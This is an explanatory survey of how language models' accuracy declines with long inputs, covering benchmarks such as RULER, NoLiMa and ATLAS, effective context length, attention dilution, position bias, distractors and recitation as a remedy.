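GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, tests whether a model can trace links. The prompt lists the connections in a network. Suppose they include A → B, B → C and D → C. The parents of C are B and D, and the model can find them by looking for every line that ends in C. To find the node two steps from A, it must first find B and then search again for lines that start with B. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the named nodes that are right) and recall R (the share of the right nodes that the model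 names):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the right answer has four nodes and the model names five, three of them correctly, then P is 0.6, R is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67.

OOLong-Synth uses questions that require evidence from the whole input, such as which of two labels occurs more often among entries scattered through the text. A model that overlooks part of the input may well get the answer wrong.

### The first curves

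In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied how accuracy depends on where the needed text is in the input. They gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. The others were distractors, which a search system had picked because they resembled the question. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo with 20 passages, or about 4,000 tokens.

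| Position of the answer | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |

Accuracy was highest when the answer was at the start of the input, lower when it was at the end, and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory, without any passages, and did slightly worse when given passages with the answer in the middle.

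Even then, the dip did not always appear. In a second task, the model had to look up a random identifier in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect wherever the pair was in the list, while several other models did worse when it was in the middle.

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) varied the length instead. It uses 13 tasks that software can generate at any length: eight kinds of needle search, one task of tracing variables, two of finding frequent words, and two of answering questions among distracting passages. Every model tested had an advertised window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half scored at least 85.6% at that length. The paper used this threshold for satisfactory performance because it was the score of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights at 4,000 tokens.

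Eight of RULER's 13 tasks test retrieval, so its average score is weighted towards that skill. The benchmark has also become too easy for the best models. Huang, Wang and colleagues left its aggregation tasks out of their 2026 benchmark because frontier models' scores had reached the ceiling.

### Effective context length

Effective context length is the input length up to which a model still meets a stated accuracy on a stated task. For a task T and a threshold t,

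effective length(T, t) = the longest tested length at which accuracy on T is at least t, there and at all shorter lengths

The result depends heavily on t. GPT-4, with an advertised window of 128,000 tokens, had these average scores on RULER:

| Input length in tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, average score | 96.6% | 96.3% | 95.2% | 93.2% | 87.0% | 81.2% |

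The model's effective length was 64,000 tokens under Hsieh and colleagues' threshold of 85.6%. It would be 16,000 tokens at a threshold of 95% and the full 128,000 at 80%. The accuracy curve has no obvious break that would justify choosing one threshold over the others.

A threshold can also be relative to the model's own score on short inputs. This separates the effect of length from general ability, but it can give a long effective length to a model that was never very accurate. A relative threshold is therefore more useful for comparing how length affects different models, while a user who needs nine correct answers out of ten is better served by an absolute one.

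### Matching by meaning

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) modifies the needle test by removing the words shared between the question and the needle. In one needle, a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden, because the question's wording doesn't point to the right sentence.

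At 32,000 tokens, all but two of the models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Modarressi and colleagues define a model's effective length as the longest input at which it keeps at least 85% of its short-text score. For GPT-4o, that was 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of its context window. Missing knowledge cannot explain the drop, because GPT-4o almost always connected the opera house to Dresden when the text was short.

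*Context Rot*, a July 2025 report from Chroma, covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. According to its summary, quoted in the online notes *long context*, performance "grows increasingly unreliable as input length grows". In needle tests, accuracy fell faster with length when the question and the needle were less similar in meaning, and adding distractors lowered accuracy further.

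For people who build chat assistants, the most useful comparison in this report tested models on questions about a user's earlier conversations. Models answered each question once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All models did better with the short version. The difference shows how much a perfect search system would help. A real one would help less, because it sometimes leaves out relevant passages.

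Chroma sells retrieval software, which companies buy to keep prompts short, so it has a commercial interest in this result. However, *NoLiMa* and the document tests of 2026 found similar results. The interest matters more for Chroma's choice of comparison, because a seller of retrieval software has little reason to test how often retrieval fails.

### Questions about documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest of the newer studies, covering 35 open models and 172 billion tokens. Roig, who works at the software company Kamiwaza AI, filled a database with invented facts and then used fixed templates to turn them into documents and questions. Every question therefore has a known answer, no model can have seen the documents in training, and scoring needs no LLM judge.

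Some questions require finding a fact in a single document, and others require counting, adding or comparing across documents. The rest are trap questions about people, organisations or details that the documents do not mention, so any specific answer to them is a fabrication.

As the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the 26 models tested at both lengths lost a median of 10.4 percentage points in overall accuracy. Results ranged from a loss of 28.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B to a gain of 3.8 points for the smallest Llama model. The smallest model was wrong about three quarters of the time at both lengths, and its accuracy rose while its fabricated answers fell from 47% to 28%.

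Eleven models also took the test at 200,000 tokens. The table shows five of them, with all figures in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy, 32K | Accuracy, 128K | Accuracy, 200K | Fabrication, 32K | Fabrication, 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9 | 87.9 | 82.7 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91.2 | 80.0 | 71.7 | 12.2 | 27.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5 | 63.9 | 61.6 | 28.7 | 43.3 |
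| GLM 4.7 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 57.1 | 17.6 | 46.7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 37.7 | 7.0 | 71.6 |

Apart from the small Llama model, which improved, GLM 4.7 lost the least accuracy of any model up to 128,000 tokens. It then lost 26 points between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, so extrapolating from tests at 128,000 would have badly overestimated its accuracy. GLM 4.6's accuracy fell even more sharply, and at 200,000 tokens it invented answers to most of the trap questions. For a company that searches contracts or medical records, an invented answer may be worse than a missed fact because it gives the reader no hint that something is missing.

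Within a single model, the drop in accuracy depended heavily on the type of question. As the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on single-document questions and from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions that combine documents. With a threshold of 80%, its effective length is 200,000 tokens for single-document questions but shorter for questions that combine documents. Part of this gap comes from the test itself, because a longer input contains more documents, so the model has more to count when answering a counting question.

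These are best-case figures, because Roig reports each model at whichever of four temperatures worked best, chosen separately for each length. This hardly affects the main result, since temperature typically changed accuracy by only about 2 points at 32,000 tokens, while the median loss was 10 points. A bigger limitation is that the study includes no closed commercial models and no models from the second half of 2026.

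### Separate curves for separate abilities

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 open and closed models at eight input lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens and plotted a separate curve for each of seven abilities. Three of these are retrieval (measured with MRCR), aggregation (OOLong-Synth) and reasoning (GraphWalks). The other four are finding passages that answer a question, learning from demonstrations, understanding code and remembering conversations.

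They summarize each curve by the area under it. If s₀ to sₙ are the scores at lengths ℓ₀ to ℓₙ, then

AUC = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀)

The "8K–1M" score is the average height of the accuracy curve between the shortest and longest input. It mainly reflects accuracy on very long inputs, because each length is double the one before. The stretch from 512,000 to a million tokens makes up half of the range, while everything up to 128,000 makes up only 12%.

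The last column of the table shows the average accuracy beyond 128,000 tokens, which can be calculated because the two published averages overlap.

| Model and test | Average, 8K–128K | Average, 8K–1M | Implied average, 128K–1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, retrieval (MRCR) | 88.2 | 47.3 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.2, finding passages | 74.9 | 30.5 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, retrieval (MRCR) | 85.0 | 49.7 | 44.9 |

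The same two models averaged about 98 on learning from demonstrations over the whole range. Across the 26 models, scores fell most on retrieval and passage-finding, and less on code. Models' rankings on different abilities were only loosely related. At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, the correlation between rank on code and rank on retrieval was 0.07. Kimi K2.6 ranked 18th on the three basic tests and 6th on the four applied ones, while GPT-5.2 ranked 3rd on the basic tests and 12th on the applied ones.

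The combined score, which also includes two tests of realistic long documents, fell by an average of 24.3% when the range grew from 128,000 to a million tokens. The smallest loss was 8.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6, and the largest was 60.5%, for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. These percentages understate the decline on the seven curves, because the scores for realistic documents make up a third of the total and stay the same in both ranges.

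They also mix failures on text the model never received with failures on text it overlooked. When an input was longer than a model's window, Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of the input and asked the question anyway. GPT-5.2 has a window of 400,000 tokens, so it received less than half of a million-token input, and some of its failures at that length were on questions about text it never received. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a window of about a million tokens, so its nearly identical fall on MRCR is much better evidence that models overlook text they do receive.

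The same problem affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 25.9% and its successor Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, but Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens and Opus 4.6 has a window of a million. The problem also complicates the finding that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, decline less. Eleven of the 15 reasoning models lost less than a quarter of their score, while the models without reasoning lost between 19.8% and 60.5%, but several of the latter are older models with short windows. Huang and colleagues call this a correlation and do not attribute the difference to reasoning.

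The mixture matters to anyone who wants to know how well models use a window that is large enough for the input. It may not matter to a buyer, because a model that cannot fit the input in its window is no use for the job.

### When the task changes with the length

A drop in accuracy on longer inputs shows an effect of length only if the questions stay equally hard, and many tests do not ensure this. The clearest example is a test that takes its short items from one dataset and its long items from another. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones at every length. If 80% of the short items are easy but only 20% of the long items are, the model scores 82% on the short items and 58% on the long ones. Accuracy falls by 24 points even though length has no effect.

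The material can also change with input length within a single benchmark. LongBench v2's contexts range from 8,000 to 2 million words, but its long questions are about different material from its short ones. Huang and colleagues therefore use it only for an overall score and do not plot accuracy against length with it.

The code test is harder to interpret. Its score is an average over multiple-choice questions about a program and tasks that require a working repair, weighted by the number of each. The total number of items ranges from 213 at 32,000 tokens to 147 at 512,000. If the share of multiple-choice questions also changes, the average can change even when the model's accuracy on each kind of task stays the same. This could partly explain the comparatively flat curve for code.

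In other tests, the problem grows with the input. A longer GraphWalks prompt describes a larger network, and a longer OOLong prompt contains more entries to compare. But a longer prompt of demonstrations holds more useful examples, which can offset the accuracy lost to length. This may help explain why GPT-5.2 kept a nearly perfect score on the demonstration test even after losing the middle of the input, since the remaining examples were probably enough. The curves for retrieval and demonstrations therefore measure different things, and the gap between them does not depend only on how well a model tolerates length.

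The remedy is to keep the question and the evidence fixed and change only the surrounding text. The needle tests do this, and so does Chroma's comparison of full and shortened histories. Scores still have sampling error when the questions are fixed. With 100 questions at each length, as in most of the *ATLAS* tests, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a small rise or dip in a single curve may be due to chance.

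### The newest models

Scores have risen quickly at input lengths that the models of 2023 could not process. The website Agentpedia gives GraphWalks results from the system card for Anthropic's Mythos 5, a predecessor of the current Mythos 5.2. On the version that requires tracing links step by step, Mythos 5's F1 fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, while the older Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On the simpler task of listing a node's parents, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

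With a threshold of 85, Mythos 5 has an effective length of a million tokens for finding parents but only 256,000 for tracing, even though both tasks use the same kind of list. The step-by-step scores still decline with length, by 11.7 points for Mythos 5 and 17.8 for Opus 4.8. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so they are a lower bound on what the best models can do now.

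Model generations have become harder to compare directly because publishers replace their tests. An earlier Anthropic system card included MRCR and GraphWalks, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists only ProgramBench under long context. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* still included AA-LCR, a test of reasoning across several long documents, in its overall index. The newer version of the index, in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, has nine tests and does not include AA-LCR.

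Mirendil reports that Fern 0.1, at its full length of 10 million tokens, found a single item 100% of the time, picked out the right one among several similar keys 90% of the time, and answered 45% of the questions that required linking several facts. The three tasks rank in the same order as in the older tests. Fern's score on the same linked-fact questions in a short prompt would show how much of the failure comes from length. If that score were 50%, the longer input would have lowered accuracy by only 5 percentage points.

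Most of the evidence for other very long context windows also comes from retrieval tests. Subquadratic's model card for SubQ-1.1-Small describes training on up to two million tokens and strong retrieval in exploratory tests at up to 12 million. Given Fern's results, good retrieval at such lengths is weak evidence that a model can reason over the same amount of text.

### Whether the middle is still a problem

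The U-shaped curve from 2023 led to the common advice to put important material at the start or end of the prompt. This is easy to do, but there is little evidence that it is necessary for current models. Chroma tried 11 positions in its needle tests and saw no notable effect of position across its 18 models. In another Chroma test, models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it, and they placed the different word correctly more often when it came early. So position still mattered for some tasks in mid-2025, but accuracy did not generally dip in the middle.

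The usual scores for newer models don't show whether accuracy dips in the middle of the input, because they average over all positions. An F1 of 79.4 at a million tokens could come from equal accuracy everywhere or from near-perfect accuracy at both ends and a deep dip between them. *ATLAS* also cuts the middle out of overlong inputs, which would create a dip in any model with a short window. To detect a real dip, a tester has to move the same passage to different positions in an input that fits in the window, as *Lost in the Middle* did.

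A developer can test this with a few dozen questions from the intended application. Without such a test, it is safer to assume that the model may overlook a passage anywhere in a very long prompt, even at the beginning or end.

### Instructions from early in a session

An AI agent that works for hours has its instructions at the start of a prompt that keeps growing. Losing track of them is a different failure from missing a fact, because the model has to apply them at the right moment without a question that points to them.

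*Context Rot* grew out of a problem with agents on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software. One of its researchers recounts on a project page, also called *Context Rot*, that the agents repeated the same mistakes and forgot critical earlier information as a run went on. This is an anecdote, and the published experiments test other tasks.

In a controlled 2024 study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Kenneth Li and colleagues gave two chatbots a system prompt each, let them talk to one another, and checked during the conversation whether each still followed its instructions. Llama 2 Chat 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, long before most context windows would be full. Both models are now old, and newer ones have had much more training on following system prompts.

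In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how the number of messages affects performance when the content stays the same. They split task descriptions into pieces and revealed them one message at a time. Performance was 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole task at once. When they put the same pieces together in a single message, performance was nearly as good as with the original description. The conversations were short, so length cannot be the main cause of the drop. Models often committed to an answer before they had all the information and then failed to revise it. A long agent session can go wrong in the same way, and an observer might wrongly blame the size of the prompt.

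Long sessions also give an agent more chances to break a rule. An agent that has a 99% chance of following an instruction at each step has only a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without a violation. The number of sessions with at least one violation would therefore rise with length even if the agent's memory of the instruction never weakened. The relevant measure is the violation rate per step, early and late in the session, compared with the rate in a run where the tester repeats the instruction shortly before it applies.

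Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks". Its example is the card game Slay the Spire, in which giving the model files to store notes improved its performance three times as much as it had for Opus 4.8. This shows that the model makes good use of notes, but it does not measure how well the model follows an instruction it read a million tokens earlier, because a note brings the information back into the recent part of the prompt. Developers can do the same with important rules by having the software reinsert them at regular intervals. Adding them at the end of the prompt keeps the cached part before them valid.

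## Why longer inputs lower accuracy

Adding text to a prompt changes several things at once. The passage the model needs gets a smaller share of the attention, more of the surrounding text may resemble it, and it may end up at a position or distance that the model handles badly. The best fix depends on which of these changes lowers accuracy. If similar passages are the cause, a developer should remove those first, but if length itself is the cause, cutting any irrelevant text should help.

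### Dilution of attention

Attention weights sum to one, so every added token takes a share from the others. Suppose one relevant token has an attention score s points higher than each of N other tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is then

weight = eˢ / (eˢ + N)

With s = 10, eˢ is about 22,000, and the weight falls as follows.

| Other tokens | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
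| Weight on the relevant token | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

At a million tokens, the relevant token still has the highest score, but 98% of the attention goes to the other tokens. Solving the formula for s gives the advantage that keeps the weight at a chosen level w:

s = log N + log(w / (1 − w))

To receive an attention weight of 0.9, a token must outscore each of the others by 9.1 in an input of a thousand tokens and by 16.0 in an input of a million. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, that the advantage needed to guarantee a fixed weight grows with the logarithm of the input length. An advantage of 20 would still give a weight of 0.998 at a million tokens, so dilution matters only if real scores are too close together.

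In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a model with 0.6 billion weights. They trained it to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a query. With 500 documents, the right document accounted for 0.91 of one layer's attention output. With 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, its share was 0.01, but the output vector had shrunk by only about a third. On web search questions, the share of correct answers fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

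Part of that fall occurred because the larger collections also contained more near misses for each query. A conventional search system, which compares each document with the query separately, fell from 95.5% to 20.2% on the same collections. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2%, which is weak evidence of dilution because the search system fell almost as far.

### Sharper and sparser attention

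One remedy is to make differences between scores grow with the length of the input. Scalable softmax multiplies every score by c log N, where c is a constant, so the weight becomes

weight = 1 / (1 + N^(1 − cs))

If cs is greater than 1, the weight no longer shrinks as N grows. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that log N is the critical rate for scaling attention in a simplified model. With much less scaling, the tokens' vectors collapse to one direction, and with much more, each token attends only to itself. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) proves that the right rate depends on how many competing tokens score close to the top, so no single rate suits every attention head.

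Sparse attention reduces N instead. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash selects 512 entries, and a token with s = 10 among them gets a weight of 0.98 however long the prompt is. If the selection misses that token, its weight is zero. Another approach replaces softmax with entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens that score far enough below the highest-scoring one. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that entmax can keep a constant weight on a fixed number of relevant tokens as the input grows.

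Gollapudi and colleagues tried both remedies. With 10,000 documents and questions that require combining facts, their original model answered 0.5% correctly. Scalable softmax raised this to 56.8%. Letting the later layers attend only to the 256 highest-scoring documents raised it to 78.5%, close to the search system's 79.5%. The second result supports the dilution account well because the shortlist keeps the strongest competing documents, so the gain must come from removing thousands of weaker ones.

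Sharpening a model's attention after training is less promising. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) increased the differences between attention scores in Llama 3.1 8B by about a tenth, and accuracy fell. They suggest that a model has to learn during training to work with sharper attention.

Letting the model reason for longer also has limits, because each new token accesses the prompt through the same attention and can carry little information about a passage it barely attends to. Bansal and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on finding a bug in code and an error in a transaction log, using inputs of increasing length. Extra reasoning helped with short inputs, but the benefit nearly disappeared with long ones. They propose briefly tuning the query weight matrices on each prompt, which leaves the KV cache valid. This raised the scores of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 12.6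 and 14.1 points on two sets of long-document tasks.

### Why similar text does more harm than filler

The simple formula gives all other tokens the same score, but text that resembles the answer scores higher than unrelated text. Gao and colleagues measured the difference in the heads of Llama 3.1 8B that retrieve information. Repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky scored 7 to 10 points below the passage with the answer. Distractors, which were Wikipedia passages on the topic of the question that did not contain the answer, scored only 2 to 3 points below it. The average gap between filler and distractors was 5.83 points. Since e^5.83 is about 340, one distractor token takes as much attention as 340 filler tokens. If distractors make up 10% of the surrounding text, their share of the attention that goes to that text is

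(0.1 × 340) / (0.1 × 340 + 0.9) ≈ 0.97

The first few distractors should therefore cause most of the loss in accuracy. To test this, Gao and colleagues kept the input at 128,000 tokens and replaced more and more of the filler with distractors. For Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions, the first 10% of distractors caused 58% of the total loss. The pattern was similar in most of their other tests, including those with an 80-billion-parameter model.

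Unlike neutral filler, a distractor can also suggest a wrong answer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) studied how this affects models that reason before answering. It sorted five answers to each question by length and found that, with distractors in the prompt, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on every benchmark.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that competing sentences hurt a model's ability to find a fact far more than length does. The test hides a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of other text. When that text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave the right code 96% to 100% of the time. When it was sentences of the same form as the hidden one, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens or more. Across five small models, attention on the right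 sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while length explained 2% to 8%.

The low accuracy is weaker evidence about the models than it seems, because the long prompts contradicted themselves. Liu drew the nouns in the competing sentences at random from a list of 51, so long prompts also contained other codes for the river, about 50 on average at 32,000 tokens. Nothing in the question indicates which code is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens without such a contradiction, accuracy was 97% to 100%. The experiment shows that contradictory statements make a fact hard to retrieve, but sentences that only shared its form did little harm, at least in short prompts.

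*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using real passages and removing any distractor that contains the answer. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, answered 52.5% of questions exactly right when given only the correct passage, and 24.5% when given 19 closely related distractors as well. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less related passages of the same length raised accuracy to 30.5%, so competition from those 15 accounts for 6 of the 28 points lost. The four remaining close distractors may account for much of the rest, if the first few reduce accuracy the most. The same replacement raised a small Qwen model's accuracy by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance.

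Stronger models may gain less from cleaner prompts. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) removed distractors until a quarter of the input remained. This raised Claude Haiku's score from 0.196 to 0.279 on BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts scattered through long texts. The larger Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 already scored near the maximum with the full input.

Another experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that competition for attention is not the only cause. They shortened two kinds of 131,000-token input. The first kind was 80% distractors, and they removed distractors. The second was 80% random Wikipedia passages, and they removed those but kept all the distractors. Accuracy rose about equally in both as the inputs shrank to 47,000 tokens. If distractors took nearly all the attention, removing random passages should have helped very little. Either random passages compete for attention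 much more than repeated filler does, or shorter inputs help for some other reason.

### The pull towards the start and the end

The structure of a transformer gives some positions more influence than others, regardless of the text in them. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token has drawn equally on all three. In the second layer, it combines vectors that already include information from the first token, so the first token's influence grows. The table shows how much each token contributes to the last token's vector.

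| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of attention | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two layers of attention | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the old vector | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that with a causal mask and attention alone, the first token's share of the influence approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. Real transformers also add each layer's input to its output. This preserves more of the latest token, so influence is highest at the two ends of the prompt and lowest in the middle.

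Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, estimated how much of the old vector each layer keeps in real models, then predicted the influence of each position in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory with attention alone. They also show that position encodings that favour nearby tokens strengthen the bias towards the end of the input.

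The bias exists even before training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found it in a Qwen2 model with random weights, with and without rotary encoding, and the trained version still had it. However, the study measured how strongly a small change to each token affects the final state, and a model can still learn to find a fact in a position with little influence. Newer models differ in how well they do this. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly from every position, while Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on questions requiring inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle.

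Attention sinks are a separate effect at the start of the prompt. An attention head must distribute all its attention even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to it. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) explains that models learn to put the surplus on the first few tokens, which every later token can see. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the marker that opens the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found no sinks in small models that used a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one.

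Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help by keeping the tokens' vectors from blending together. In one head of Gemma 7B, the opening marker had the smallest value vector, so attending to it left the other tokens' vectors almost unchanged. When the researchers removed the marker, changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt affected the model's other internal states much more. Sinks may therefore also limit prompt sensitivity.

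The marker carries almost no information, so a sink does not mean that the model uses text near the start better. The sink could add to dilution by taking attention from the needed text. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning left 13.5% of attention for the content of the prompt, while a training method meant to counter dilution raised this to 41.4%. But averages like these include heads that have nothing to retrieve at that moment. In Liu's short prompts, the eight heads that attended most to the needed sentence gave it 51% to 77% of their attention.

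### Distances that training rarely covers

A model may also have had little practice at relating tokens that are far apart. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, count how often each distance occurs in training. A text of L tokens contains

f(i) = L − i

pairs of tokens at distance i. In a text of 2,048 tokens, 2,047 pairs are one token apart, but only one pair is 2,047 apart. If every training text filled this window, about a quarter of the pairs would be more than half a window apart, and a sixteenth would be more than three quarters apart. Many texts are shorter, so the real shares are lower. In SlimPajama, a public collection of training text, they were under 20% and under 5%.

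An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on sequences of 2,048 tokens and the other on sequences of 4,096. They measured each model's effective context length, defined as the longest input in which it could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model trained on longer sequences reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But both could handle 1,280 tokens after training on about 100 billion pairs of tokens that far apart. In these two models, the number of training pairs at a given distance predicted effective context length better than the length of the training sequences did.

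They also tested the explanation with STRING, a method that changes the distances in trained models without further training. It discards the largest distances and reuses smaller ones that are common in training. In a prompt of nine tokens, the last token's distances to each token are normally 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. STRING first changes them to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, then adds a small constant to the first six to set those tokens apart from the nearest ones. Across seven open models, this raised scores on the test with four hidden numbers by 18 points on average. The text stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that unfamiliar distances caused part of the failure.

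Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since trained on much longer texts. But very large distances are probably still comparatively rare, because developers tend to leave the longest texts until late in training.

### When a model can recite the evidence but not use it

All the causes so far could make a model miss the text it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length also lowers accuracy when the model can find that text. They split short problems into evidence, such as a description of a situation, and a question about it, then put up to 30,000 tokens of filler after the evidence and before the question. The problems came from MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test. In a fourth task, the model received the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them.

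With unrelated essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could repeat the evidence and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%. At about 7,000 tokens, its accuracy on the variable sums had fallen 59 points from 96%, while exact recitation had fallen only 8 points.

The researchers then tried to remove the distraction by replacing the essays with spaces. Accuracy still fell by at least 7% on every task at 30,000 tokens, for both Llama and a Mistral model with 7 billion weights. Next, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the text of the short problem. The only difference was the distance between the evidence and the question. The table shows accuracy without filler and the change, in percentage points, when 30,000 masked tokens are added.

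| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Change | Mistral 7B, no filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 97.0% | −50.0 | 66.0% | −34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

The distance between the evidence and the question cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy. When Du and colleagues put the spaces before the evidence, so that the question came right after it, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. They conclude that input length by itself lowers accuracy.

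The recitation test has a weakness, because the model recited and solved each problem in separate runs. Reciting the evidence shows that the model can find it when asked to copy it, but not that the model used all of it when answering the question directly.

Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o got every variable sum right and lost only 1.0 point on MMLU, but it lost 7.0 on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 also got every sum right, lost 3.9 points on MMLU and gained 6.2 on GSM8K. The paper also tested Claude, but its figures for Claude on the variable sums and on HumanEval are identical. At least one row must be a mistake, so neither is usable.

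### Whether spaces and masks are fair tests

Liu repeated the masking test on MMLU with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, and accuracy again fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. But the secret-code test casts doubt on what masking measures. At 32,000 tokens, the small Qwen model answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time when it could see the neutral filler and 48% to 54% when the filler was masked. The code was equally far from the question in both cases, so distance alone cannot explain the loss. Liu attributes it to the long gaps that masking creates between positions, which the model never encountered in training.

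Spaces can also lower accuracy. On MMLU, the same Qwen model scored 59.1% without filler. When the prompt had 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5% with neutral text as filler, 53.9% with masked filler and 36.0% with spaces. Long runs of spaces may be as unfamiliar to a model as gaps between positions, which could also explain why accuracy fell when the evidence was right next to the question.

These results weaken but do not refute the case that length alone is responsible. Finding a code is easier than solving a problem, and Liu did not test MMLU with visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens. Du and colleagues came closest to such a test by using essays that had little to do with the questions, and accuracy fell considerably. Small models seem to reason less well after a lot of irrelevant text, even when they can still copy the evidence. It is unclear whether current leading models do too, because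 both masking studies used models with at most 8 billion weights.

### Reciting the evidence first

If a model can still find the evidence in a long input, it can turn the problem into a short one. Du and colleagues first ask the model to recite everything relevant to the question, then start a new prompt with only the recited text and the question. The second prompt is short, so it adds little computation beyond reading the long input.

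This raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on GSM8K problems with 26,250 tokens of essays. GPT-4o's largest gain on two question-answering tasks from RULER was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4%, on the harder task at 32,000 tokens.

Picking out the relevant facts before answering seems to help even with short inputs, so not all of the gain comes from shortening the input. On the harder task, GPT-4o gained 2.0 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.2 points at 128,000. Mistral improved from 70.6% to 76.2% with no filler.

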